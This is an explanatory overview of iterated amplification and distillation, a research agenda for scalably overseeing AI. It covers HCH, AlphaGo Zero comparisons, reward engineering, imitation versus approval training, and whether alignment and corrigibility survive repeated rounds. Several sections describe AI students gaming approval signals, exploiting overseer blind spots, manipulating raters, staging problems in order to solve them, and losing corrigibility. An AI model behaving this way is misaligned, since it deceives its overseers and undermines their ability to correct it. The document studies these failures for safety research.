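# Iterated amplification and distillation: training weaker models with signals from stronger systems

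## What iterated amplification and distillation is

Iterated amplification and distillation is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI system on tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. A person works on a hard question with several copies of the current model, and together they give a better answer than the person or the model would alone. A new model then learns to produce such answers by itself, quickly and with little compute. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. The method is also called "iterated amplification", "iterated distillation and amplification" or "IDA".

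The amplification step makes the overseer, whoever or whatever supplies the training signal, more capable. The distillation step uses what a system produces or approves to train a model that takes less compute to run than that system.

### Tasks without a training signal

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing, in order to improve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In a board game, a program can compute the score. No program can score how well a car is driven, but a person can demonstrate good driving or judge the result. For some tasks, neither a program nor a single person can provide the signal. For example, nobody can run the security of a large computer network alone, or follow enough of what is happening on it to judge a model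 that does.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be far from the best possible. The developer could instead train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. A substitute such as user satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a model trained hard to raise satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate the people who give them while the transit system gets worse.

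*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. Training that keeps a model close to human behaviour, such as imitation, carries less risk but limits the model to roughly human ability. A model can go well past human ability if it is trained to find its own way to a distant reward, but nobody knows how to specify a reward that captures everything people care about. IDA is an attempt to exceed human ability using only the lower-risk kind of training.

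It relies on decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help answer it. A person who cannot compare the two transit designs at a glance can still ask smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. These questions can be split further. Usefulness depends partly on general performance, which depends on how often each system would be out of service, how average speeds and waiting times compare, and what the last mile of a journey would cost. Cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption during the works, and the effect on the city's landscape.

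Some of the smallest questions are matters of fact, but combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept and how to weigh immediate drawbacks against later ones. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn those judgements while it learns to answer the questions.

### The loop

In the 2018 paper, H is the human expert, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is the composite system of H working with several copies of X. In the simplest version, H breaks a question Q into subquestions one at a time. A copy of X answers each subquestion, and H reads the answer before choosing the next. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer, A. X then trains to predict A from Q alone, without the steps in between.

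In the first of two rounds on the transit designs, the starting model, X₀, answers at random. H asks it for help but ignores its random answers. H can still answer small questions unaided, such as which design has the shorter waiting time on one route. The first student, X₁, learns to copy these answers.

In the second round, H answers the larger question of which design performs better overall. H asks copies of X₁ the small questions about waiting times, speeds and delays, weighs their answers and writes an overall answer. The second student, X₂, learns to give that answer in a single step. By the third round, this question is itself a small one, and H can give it to X₂ while judging how useful each design is. For this to work, the training questions must include the subquestions H will ask, as well as the questions people care about for their own sake.

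Human time is expensive, so the paper adds a second model, H′, which learns from records of H's choices how to pick subquestions and combine the answers. H′ then produces most of the training data in H's place. Cotra instead starts with a model that already imitates H at close to human level, which she admits was beyond the systems of the time. In her example, H is a personal assistant who has one copy of the model schedule a meeting, another order lunch and a third handle the client's budget, and so does the job better than an assistant without help.

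The order of strength is easy to get backwards. In the second round it should be:

X₁ < X₂ < Amplify^H(X₁)

The teacher, Amplify^H(X₁), is stronger than the student X₂ that learns from it, because it can spend far more computation on each question and the student only approximates the result. X₂ should still be stronger than X₁. The "weak experts" in the title of *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* are weak only before amplification. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, the supervisor is weaker than the student, and researchers hope the student will do better than the labels it learns from.

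In the overview *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), amplification raises a model's ability from x to x + a, and distillation then reduces it to x + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is greater than d. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gain can be small, since ten copies working together need only do 10% better than one copy to provide a useful training signal. They add that the copies may work one after another, and that H does not have to manage the rivalries and conflicting interests of a human team.

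Small gains from each round can add up to a large one. A reader of Cotra's outline calculated how many people each student would imitate if H consulted two copies of the model each time and every student copied its teacher perfectly. The first student would imitate one person, the second three, and the nth 2ⁿ − 1. The tenth would imitate 1,023 people and still answer in one step. Real students copy imperfectly, so these numbers are upper bounds.

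A safe training method is competitive if it costs only slightly more than the best unsafe method and performs only slightly worse. Christiano insists on this because developers will be under pressure to do without safety if it is expensive. He would like the extra cost, as a share of the total, to shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates training competitiveness (the cost of producing the system) from performance competitiveness (how good the finished system is). Cotra expects IDA to compete well on running costs, since the finished product is an ordinary trained model, but she leaves the cost of training as an open question.

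### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

The loop worked in board games before anyone tried it on questions. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call their version expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The slow "expert" is a tree search, a program that looks ahead through many continuations of a game. The fast "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the moves the search would choose. The apprentice then guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and a new apprentice learns from this stronger expert.

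Their results for the board game Hex show the effect of one round of the cycle. The apprentice, choosing moves with no lookahead, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so distillation had lost almost no playing strength. Guided by this apprentice, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. The guidance made the search take twice as long, but doubling the length of the unguided search raised its win rate only to 56%. Anthony and colleagues also note that, in each round, the improved expert's lead over the old apprentice limits how good the new apprentice can be.

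AlphaGo Zero, the program with which the AI company DeepMind surpassed human play at Go in 2017, has the same structure. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs, a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations turns p into better move probabilities, π. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces the quantity

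(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the actual winner of the game. The second term is distillation: it pulls the network's first guesses towards the conclusions of the search. Here the student stayed well behind its teacher. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where 200 points correspond to winning three games in four.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) treated AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his proposal. The program's search corresponds to H with many copies of X, and its network corresponds to X.

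The analogy breaks down at the first term of the formula. The rules of Go determine who won, and training uses that result as z. The search does not play games out at random to see who wins. Silver and Hassabis (2017) list this in *AlphaGo Zero* as one of the program's differences from its predecessors, and fig points out in *fig's shortform*, a note on LessWrong, that Christiano's post gets this detail wrong. The search therefore gets information about who wins through v, which stays accurate because training keeps correcting it against real results.

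Iterated amplification has no signal like z from outside the loop to determine whether one transit design is better than another. What counts as "better" depends only on how H splits the question and recombines the answers. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, Christiano and Amodei write that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

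This makes the scheme attractive, because it could then apply where no score exists. It is also a weakness. In the discussion under his 2017 post, Christiano grants that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Even a game between two very bad players has a winner, so the system can learn from the result. If H and the copies of X drift into nonsense together, there is no final score to reveal it. Christiano says this worry partly motivated the 2018 paper's experiments, which used toy problems with known answers.

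### HCH, the limit of the loop

If nothing outside defines the right answer, it is fair to ask what the loop is heading towards. Christiano's reply is an imaginary object that he named HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Picture a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, without end. In the notation above:

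HCH = Amplify^H(HCH)

Adding another layer of helpers changes nothing, because the helpers already have all the layers below them. Cotra describes a similar equilibrium in AlphaGo Zero, where the network can no longer predict how the search will change its choices.

HCH's tree of consultations grows exponentially with depth, so no computer could run it, but it is useful as a definition. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post on the scheme's claims, explains that what the overseer "would want" means whatever repeated amplification of the overseer arrives at. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise account he had of a person's considered judgement, but he also said it had plenty of problems.

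A trained model at best approximates HCH, and it need not work like HCH internally. Each round of training splits problems only one level deep, and the student never has to reproduce even that split. Christiano and colleagues expect the student to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which they consider an advantage because solving every piece separately can be very inefficient.

### From blog posts to a research programme

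The central idea predates AlphaGo Zero. In December 2014 Christiano was writing about agents that take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. The overseer had to be clever enough to rate those actions, so he proposed letting it consult the agent. He defined HCH in January 2016 and compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Cotra's 2018 outline gave newcomers a readable account, and the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei appeared that October. OpenAI described the work as "in its very early stages". Christiano also collected the main posts in a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, where he suggests that the intuitions behind the scheme may matter more than the scheme itself.

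### What has to be true

The proposal depends on three claims. One is that amplification produces an overseer that is more capable and still aligned. In Cotra's ambitious version of the capability claim, at least some people, given enough time, memory and assistants as able as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. By this definition, a robot that tries to paint a wall the colour its owner would like, but picks the wrong blue, is aligned but not very competent. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a system made of aligned parts can fail to be aligned.

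Distillation must then keep the overseer's good properties. The student should behave as the overseer would, without acquiring aims of its own or losing things the overseer cared about. A student can match the overseer on every training question and still differ from it on other questions.

Finally, the training signal has to be hard to game. The student in the 2018 paper copies answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications will have the overseer score the student's work instead. A student trained for high scores may learn to write transit assessments that impress H and the helpers, whether or not the assessments are sound. Each round's student serves as the helper in the next round, so any flaw the overseer misses becomes part of the next overseer.

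## Theory: how an amplified overseer can give a training signal

Even when an overseer is better at the task than the student, training needs a score for each thing the student does or an example for it to copy, and someone has to work out how to get either from the overseer. In his slides on the scheme, Christiano (2017) wrote that the key challenge was to produce a reward function. He listed three ways an expert can train a weaker agent: give it feedback, let it imitate, or let it infer what the expert is aiming for. Following the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey, he called the difficulty of making any of these work the reward engineering problem.

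A student, A, learns by reinforcement learning, shifting towards whatever behaviour earns more reward. Each attempt produces a transcript, τ, which an evaluation procedure turns into a reward r between 0 and 1. The procedure may consult an overseer, H, any number of times. H here means the whole amplified overseer, not the person alone. It is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to find an evaluation procedure under which A earns the most reward by making good decisions too.

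This is a large assumption, since the whole purpose of amplification is to produce such an H. Christiano argues that the problem stays hard even under it.

### Scoring, copying and inferring

The most direct way to produce a training signal is for H to read the transcript and score it. Suppose A proposes a transit design and H knows more than A about what makes a design good. A's best guess at H's verdict is then also its best guess at how good the design is, so A gains nothing by aiming for H's approval instead of a good design.

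However, A may know more than H about one subject, which is how A arrived at its own action. If asked for an original picture, A might lightly alter an existing one, and H would have to check every picture in the world to be sure of catching it. H then lacks what Christiano calls informed oversight, the ability to find out everything A knows about how good its action is. Without informed oversight, A may also find actions that earn high scores by exploiting H's blind spots.

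H could instead do the task many times, and A could train to produce transcripts that look like H's. One way to measure the similarity is to train a discriminator to tell the two sets of transcripts apart, and to reward A whenever the discriminator is wrong. This does not solve the problem of the copied picture, since the discriminator may be no better at detecting the copy than H was. H could at least ask to see how A made the picture, but the discriminator cannot look inside A, because it is not supposed to be told whether A or H produced the work.

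Imitation has a further problem when H is more capable than A. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks into towers quickly, and 99% of the towers stay standing. When A stacks at that speed, every tower falls down. A could succeed by stacking slowly, but H never does this, so A has no demonstration of it to imitate.

Imitation steers A away from that method. Of H's transcripts, 1% show a fast attempt that ends in a collapse, and none show a slow attempt that ends in a standing tower. A fast collapse therefore resembles H more than a slow success does, so A learns to build fast and fail. An overseer who scored the results would favour the slow method as soon as A tried it.

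Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses H's demonstrations to infer what reward H seems to be maximising, and trains A on that reward. A can then reach the goal in its own way, but the demonstrations leave much of the goal unspecified. If H always builds tall, stable towers quickly, the demonstrations contain no evidence about how much height to give up for stability, or how much quality to give up for speed. A less skilled builder has to make these trade-offs. H could answer questions about them, but the learning algorithm would then need a model of how H's statements relate to H's goals, which is much more complex than fitting a function to H's behaviour.

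Even a well-fitted reward function has to evaluate A's transcripts, so it misses what a direct evaluator would miss. A function that evaluated possible states of the world might avoid this problem, but only for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and it was unclear whether the most effective agents would work that way. Christiano therefore thought direct evaluation was more promising than inverse reinforcement learning, unless someone found a better way to represent the reward.

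### Meeting halfway

Christiano also tried to make imitation work by having the demonstrator adapt to the student. In the Arbital article *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a game with three players: Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the student; and Eva, a second AI system that guesses which of two attempts came from Arthur. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task, while Arthur trains to pass for Hugh. In the version meant for regular use, Eva's reward is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur's rewards are the reverse.

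With the blocks, Eva would quickly learn to tell the players apart by their speed. Hugh would have to slow down to fool Eva, so his demonstrations would include the slow method Arthur needs.

The method can teach only tasks that both players can complete in ways Eva cannot tell apart, which Arbital calls the "intersection" of their abilities. This can be much less than either player can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Further rounds of amplification would have to make up the difference, and Christiano was less sure that they would do so here than in schemes where H scores the student.

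He liked that Arthur's reward never depends on anything outside the guessing game. Hugh alone chooses how to achieve results in the world, so training gives Arthur no reason to find a strange and dangerous way of producing a tower. If Arthur caused a catastrophe and Eva recognised it, she could also tell him apart from Hugh, who would be very unlikely to cause one.

Hugh has to understand Eva's model well enough to act within its limits, and finding a method that suits someone else's abilities can be harder than doing the task. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has questioned many parts of Christiano's scheme, suggested a trial-and-error version in which the overseer makes the lessons harder until the model stops learning, then makes them easier and tries another approach, as a teacher does with a child.

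### Making scores usable

Direct evaluation also has several ordinary problems, and Christiano proposed a fix for each. One is that people are bad at putting numbers on things. Suppose two transit designs deserve 70 and 71 points, and each score has an independent error of about 10 points. The difference between the scores then has an error of about 14 points, far larger than the real gap of one point. Christiano compares this to judging a cup of coffee by estimating how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracting.

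It should be easier for H to look at both options and say which is better, and by how much. Call this judgement C(a, a′). It is positive when action a is better than a′, and swapping the actions changes only the sign:

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

Two agents each propose an action. The agent that proposed a receives the reward C(a, a′), and the agent that proposed a′ receives C(a′, a), which makes the game zero-sum. At equilibrium, neither agent proposes an action that is plainly worse than another it could have thought of.

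The guarantee is useful because it holds even when H's preferences are inconsistent. If H prefers buses to trams, trams to a metro, and the metro to buses, no set of scores can represent those preferences. The agents would settle into a mixture of the three, as players do in rock, paper, scissors, but they would never propose a fourth design that loses to all of them.

As Arbital's *Efficient feedback* points out, the same comparison also works at any level of student ability, while developers would have to keep adjusting an absolute scoring scale as the student improved. But H can often carry out only one of the two actions and has to guess how the other would have turned out, which adds noise to the signal.

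Another problem is that some consequences take decades to appear, and an agent can't learn from rewards that arrive that late. Christiano saw no real alternative to putting H's predictions into the reward, so that H judges both what will probably happen and how good it would be. Before judging, H may carry out the action and watch its early effects. The student's foresight is then limited by H's, so an unaided person could teach only human-level foresight. Christiano proposed to overcome this limit by treating good reasoning as a short-term task, which people can supervise, and then letting the resulting reasoner run for longer.

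H also needs a common unit for measuring different decisions, because A will be unsure what H values. Asking how many dollars would make the user indifferent between two actions can distort A's behavior. If H might conclude that dollars are worthless, every decision would be worth an enormous number of dollars in that case, and A would act mainly to suit that version of H. Christiano suggests a unit whose value changes less, such as a mixture of a minute of the user's time and a small fraction of a day's income.

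Decisions also vary in their stakes. A user might pay one cent to change one decision and $10,000 to change another. If large and small decisions were equally common, A could ignore the small ones, but the small ones matter when they are far more common. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is worth $1,000 and the rest are worth $1 each. The large decision and the 999 small ones then matter about equally in total, but in ordinary training a rare, huge reward would interrupt a long run of tiny ones.

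The remedy is importance sampling, which means showing the important cases more often and reducing their reward to match. In this example, the developer could make large decisions half of all training cases. They would then appear 500 times as often as before, so the developer divides their reward by 500, from $1,000 to $2. Small decisions would appear about half as often, so their reward doubles to about $2. Every case now has a reward of similar size, and each group contributes as much to the total as it did before:

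| | Natural share × reward | Training share × adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large decisions | 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 | 0.5 × $2 = $1 |
| Small decisions | 0.999 × $1 = about $1 | 0.5 × about $2 = about $1 |

Importance sampling does not create new examples, though. If a kind of disaster has happened twice, showing A the same two cases thousands of times may teach it little about the next one, and nobody can oversample a danger they have not thought of. Christiano suggested simulations for such cases but did not think anyone really knew how to handle them.

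Finally, a student that begins at random may rarely earn a reward. If the task is writing an email, for example, nearly every string of characters is useless. Developers often give partial credit for promising attempts. Christiano would treat partial credit and demonstrations as hints for early training that fade out as the real reward takes over. He does not want them to redefine the task.

### Paying for the overseer

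All these repairs make H's work more complicated, and it already takes a lot of resources. A reward function that predicts consequences and weighs values may need far more computation than the student it trains.

Christiano's answer is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the student acts in every episode but H evaluates only some of them. Suppose the student costs 1 unit per action, an evaluation costs 10 units, and H evaluates a fraction f of the actions. The average cost per action is then:

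1 + 10f

Suppose H costs ten times as much per action as the student. If H evaluates every action, training costs 11 times as much as running the student alone. If H evaluates one action in ten, the cost doubles. Christiano therefore says that such an overseer must judge fewer than a tenth of the student's actions to keep its total cost below the student's. Elsewhere he mentions an overhead of about 10% as the goal for iterated amplification, which would let H judge only one action in 100.

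The student has to learn something from the other 99 cases. It can still use them to learn how the world responds to its actions, and if that is most of what it needs to learn, it needs H's judgements only to learn which results to aim for. H can also choose which cases to judge, and Arbital recommends spending human effort where it will be most informative. Robotics researchers also wanted such methods, for their own reasons. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes robots that keep learning while people use them, in places where the reward may depend on something as hard to measure as the user's emotional state.

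However, a few evaluations may not be enough to determine what H wants, because two reward functions can agree on every case H has judged and disagree on the rest. Christiano called it a big open question whether the resources required could be reduced enough.

He argues that an imperfect reward function is enough if it captures people's preferences as far as the student can tell. Whenever two outcomes have the same expected reward, the student should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. An overseer with much more computation than the student might meet that standard, even if neither fully understands what people want.

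### Three forms of amplification

Developers can build these signals into the amplification and distillation loop in different ways. Hubinger distinguishes imitative amplification, where the student learns to give the amplified overseer's own answer, from approval-based amplification, where it learns to give the answer the overseer rates most highly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains by reinforcement learning on the predictions. In the recursive form, the user first trains an agent A₁ without help, and A₁ then helps the user judge a more capable agent, A₂. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge Aₖ.

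One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train a helper for it in the same way.

| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
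|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer provides | Answers to copy | Ratings of single answers | Feedback on outcomes |
| The student trains to | Match the overseer's answer | Earn the highest rating | Earn the most predicted reward over time |
| Perfect training leads to | HCH, a tree of people | People and approval-maximising models | People and reward-maximising models |
| Ideas no person would have | Not from the student | Possible | Possible |

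Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues compare this with finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, which can take a very long time even though a proposed route is quick to check. They admit that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is no easier than giving it. It can hold if the student must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

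Splitting up an evaluation can leave some criteria unchecked. If the helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and prose, but nobody checks whether it copies another book, training may not discourage the writer from copying. Leike and colleagues hope that one agent could propose a list of criteria while another looks for what is missing.

Hubinger thinks the most important difference is what perfect training would produce. Imitative amplification would produce HCH. People may disagree about whether HCH is safe, but they can reason about it because the tree contains only people. With approval-based amplification, the tree also contains models, each of which has learned to win the approval of the people below it. Judging whether that tree is safe would require knowing what such models do, and they might well game the approval signal. Recursive reward modelling has the same difficulty, because its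 tree contains models that maximise a learned reward.

Approval could be made to lead back to HCH by having people write down their own answer before seeing the student's, then rate how close the two are. Hubinger doubts that this would prevent gaming, because a person has to read the student's answer to rate it, and reading it may change their mind.

The argument for approval and reward modelling is that people can often recognise good ideas they could not have come up with. A student trained for approval can offer such ideas, while a perfect imitator offers only what the overseer would have said. The student can also offer bad ideas that sound good. Hubinger warns that if the faults in these ideas take years to show, approval-based training will look more successful than it is. Recursive reward modelling can also reward plans that unfold over many steps, which makes it more useful but gives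 the student more room to pursue goals the user did not intend.

### Imitation or reinforcement

Imitation therefore seems the more cautious choice for safety. But Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that tested ways of splitting up tasks, moved towards having the overseer evaluate the student's work.

According to Wei Dai, one of Christiano's reasons was the block tower problem on a larger scale. Amplification may produce an overseer whose behavior the student can't represent. Training the student to copy the overseer as closely as possible is then a poor approach, because the closest copy may fail at the task, like the tower that is built fast but falls down.

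His other reason was competitiveness. Suppose experience shows that some action X works, but finding out why is very hard. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would learn to do X, but an overseer that approves only of what it understands would never teach it. Enough rounds of amplification might produce an overseer that understands X, but by then rival agents would be using an action Y that is even harder to explain. Christiano could not see how training on demonstrations would stay competitive unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control* gives a more general form of his view, which is that safety researchers should assume developers can train systems on tasks where performance feedback exists, and should count on little else about how those systems work.

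Wei Dai doubted that reinforcement learning added anything. He could think of three reasons developers use it: nobody can demonstrate the task, ratings are easier to get than demonstrations, or they want the student to outperform the demonstrator. None of these seemed to apply, since the amplified overseer can demonstrate the task at the level the student is meant to reach.

He also thought Christiano's approach left a gap in security. Christiano hoped that a smart overseer that could see the student's reasoning would notice an attempt to deceive it. But the student could exploit a flaw in the overseer's evaluation without trying to. Reinforcement learning tries many variations and keeps those that score well, and one might score well because a train of thought on an unrelated subject happens to trigger the flaw. An overseer looking for deceptive plans would find none, because the training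 process, not the student, had found the flaw.

Hubinger expects imitating human language to be competitive for work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. His optimism depends on people being able to break hard problems into easier ones. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, imitative amplification will not solve them. In an exchange with Wei Dai, he said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation.

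The choice between imitation and approval may be less clear-cut than this suggests. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes an overseer who searches a set of possible answers for the one that an amplified overseer would rate most highly. A student that imitates this overseer copies answers selected for approval, and may inherit the same tricks. Wei Dai objected that this no longer sounded like imitation learning. William_S replied that a person allowed to do anything could also run such a search. Instructions could forbid it, but the system might then be much less capable. He would use imitation wherever people can split a problem without such searches, and approval only where they cannot.

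Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead of the student the overseer is. If the student can nearly match the overseer, demonstrations contain most of what it needs, and Wei Dai is right that there is little reason to accept the extra risk of reinforcement learning. If the overseer is far ahead, or the student has learned things from experience that the overseer cannot reconstruct, demonstrations leave out approaches the student needs, such as building the tower slowly. The arguments alone cannot show which case is more common, and this may vary by task.

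Developers can also mix the signals. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. Hubinger describes a version of amplification in which the student trains both to imitate the overseer and to give answers that help the overseer do well at a measurable task. If developers gradually shift all the weight to imitation, perfect training still leads to HCH. They could instead let the student pursue the task reward as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. How safe that would be depends on how they measure the distance and on whether a small departure from HCH can do serious harm.

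## Theory: whether alignment survives repeated distillation

The case for expecting a long series of students to stay aligned is an argument by induction. It works like a row of dominoes, where the first one falls and each one knocks over the next:

1. The first overseer is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user wants.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. If a model is aligned, so is the system of a person working with copies of it.
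3. Distillation preserves alignment. If an overseer is aligned, so is the student that learns from it.
4. Every later model is therefore aligned, however many rounds the developers run.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold in every round. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra calls conditions like these necessary but probably not sufficient. Christiano adds that the overseer must be smart enough relative to the student, so amplification must produce intelligence as well as alignment. He likes the argument because it splits one hard problem into two that each look easier, though he expects nearly all the difficulty to be in one of them.

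A person is an imperfect first overseer. Tricks, threats and faults in the software that collects the person's judgements can make those judgements badly wrong, and a student that imitates the person will be wrong on the same inputs.

The distillation premise depends heavily on the training signal, and rewards carry more risk than imitation. One reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asked whether a model rewarded for reasonable actions would create situations that call for them, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. A possible fix is to reward each change in how good the situation looks to a person, so that the penalty for staging the threat cancels the reward for ending it. But those changes add up to the total improvement, so training again pushes the model toward whatever situation looks best to people, which this kind of training was meant to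 avoid. The reply was that pursuing this goal is acceptable over short periods.

### How small losses add up

If each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then alignment survives n rounds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 after 10 rounds, 0.61 after 50 and 0.37 after 100.

Real rounds are unlikely to be independent. The 1% might be the chance that the training method has a basic fault, in which case it fails in every round or in none, and the chance of reaching round 50 intact is still 0.99. The risk per round could also rise, because later models work on questions that are harder for people to check. If the risk is 1% for 25 rounds and 3% for the next 25, the chance of reaching round 50 intact falls to about 0.36. A misaligned model also helps to supervise its successor, which makes further losses of alignment more likely. But if models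 can repair faults in their successors, alignment lost in round 10 could be restored by round 50.

Errors also build up within a round. If a person consults ten helpers, each with a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad helper is enough to spoil the answer, then almost 10% of answers are spoiled. A student that copies those answers inherits the higher rate. If this repeats each round, a model that misbehaves once in a million times leads after six rounds to one that misbehaves about 63% of the time.

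### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed adding a repair step to the loop, which he called reliability amplification. Engineers already protect computers against random faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If three copies each err 10% of the time, and err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

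If three copies each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all three err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10%. Identical copies of one network are likely to share many of their errors. Voting can also raise the error rate. On a question that each copy gets wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three independent copies is wrong 97.2% of the time.

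Open-ended decisions are also harder to vote on than arithmetic problems. In Christiano's scheme, three agents discuss a decision, then each proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. This works only if well-behaved agents can recognise each other's good proposals. Suppose 99 of 100 possible proposals are good and each agent picks one at random. If the agents cannot tell which of the others' proposals are good, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

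An agent may also choose a first step that makes sense only as part of a long plan it has not shared, and if that agent later fails, the others cannot continue the plan. The agents need roughly equal abilities too, since two well-meaning people might lose every argument with a malicious superintelligence.

All this discussion takes time away from the task, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. It is worthwhile only if each round of ordinary amplification adds more capability than the system loses in restoring its reliability. Suppose a round adds 10 points of capability and makes errors nine times as common, while a repair step removes 3 points and cuts errors to a third. Two repairs then restore the original error rate and leave a gain of 4 points. If each repair removed 6 points, the system would end up less capable than it began. Christiano thought it plausible but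 far from certain that the gains would exceed the losses.

### Security amplification

Voting does not help against an input that misleads every copy. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find, even if the developers do not know which inputs these are.

Christiano's main idea was meta-execution, a form of decomposition in which no copy of the model sees the whole input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy reads "not", another reads "playing", and others work out what the sentence means by asking those copies questions, so no copy has to read the whole phrase. An attacker could then cause a failure only by getting the system to produce the phrase by itself, and the copies randomise their wording to make this difficult.

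Arguments that persuade people without good reason are harder to take apart. A person could check each step, then check the record of that check, and so on, but an argument might pass every check and still be wrong. Christiano could not construct a plausible example, and he was unsure whether such an argument could fairly be called unreasonably persuasive.

He later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own. One critic pointed out that many small agents passing notes can carry out any computation a computer can, including a harmful one that a hostile input has set up, without any agent reading anything suspicious. Wei Dai suggested that a person's sense of how to be helpful may fail on tiny fragments of a problem, just as a translator may be able to use their skill only on whole sentences. Security amplification would at best remove weaknesses that came from the person, since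 distillation can introduce its own.

### Corrigibility

Christiano hopes that repeated amplification and distillation will preserve corrigibility, a disposition to accept and assist correction. He does not rely on every round copying a person's values exactly, a requirement that would make the compounding losses alarming. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) defines the term broadly, as helping users find and fix mistakes in the system, keeping them informed, leaving them in control of their resources, and helping ensure that the system keeps doing all of this.

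If a model is slightly wrong about what its user wants from a transit system and simply pursues that mistaken goal, it has a reason to build successors that pursue it too. A corrigible model with the same error can still recognise that its user would prefer to be understood more accurately, so it has a reason to build successors that understand the user better. Christiano compares the corrigible series to a walker at the bottom of a ravine, whose small missteps lead back to the path, rather than one on a balance beam, who could fall after any misstep.

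A corrigible model is like a space probe that operators can reprogram by radio. The operators can improve clumsy software as long as the probe accepts new instructions, but if they accidentally install software that ignores the radio, they can never correct the mistake. Similarly, corrigibility lets people correct a wide range of errors, but not the loss of corrigibility itself.

Christiano also thinks corrigibility is easier to learn than values. A model doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that people dislike being lied to, or that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button. He distinguishes a corrigible model from one that defers to people only because deference serves a goal it shares with them. The second kind of model becomes their adversary if its version of the goal differs even slightly from theirs.

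Yudkowsky worries that a system may seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when a more intelligent version reconsiders the principle it was following. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule that it examines and might reject. He accepts that a learned disposition can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and so cannot itself protect against such failures.

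It is also unclear what would pull a model back towards corrigibility. Training can do this only where the overseer can measure corrigibility, and the motive behind an action is hard to measure. Some later critics like the idea that a model close enough to corrigibility would be pulled back towards it, but they doubt that training a model to satisfy people's immediate preferences will get it that close. They would instead make corrigibility the model's only goal.

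### Armstrong's objections

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, doubts that "preserving alignment" is a meaningful idea, because a system is usually aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence which messages people send. Each round of the loop gives the student harder tasks and more options than its predecessor had, so the predecessor's good behaviour is only weak evidence that the student will be aligned.

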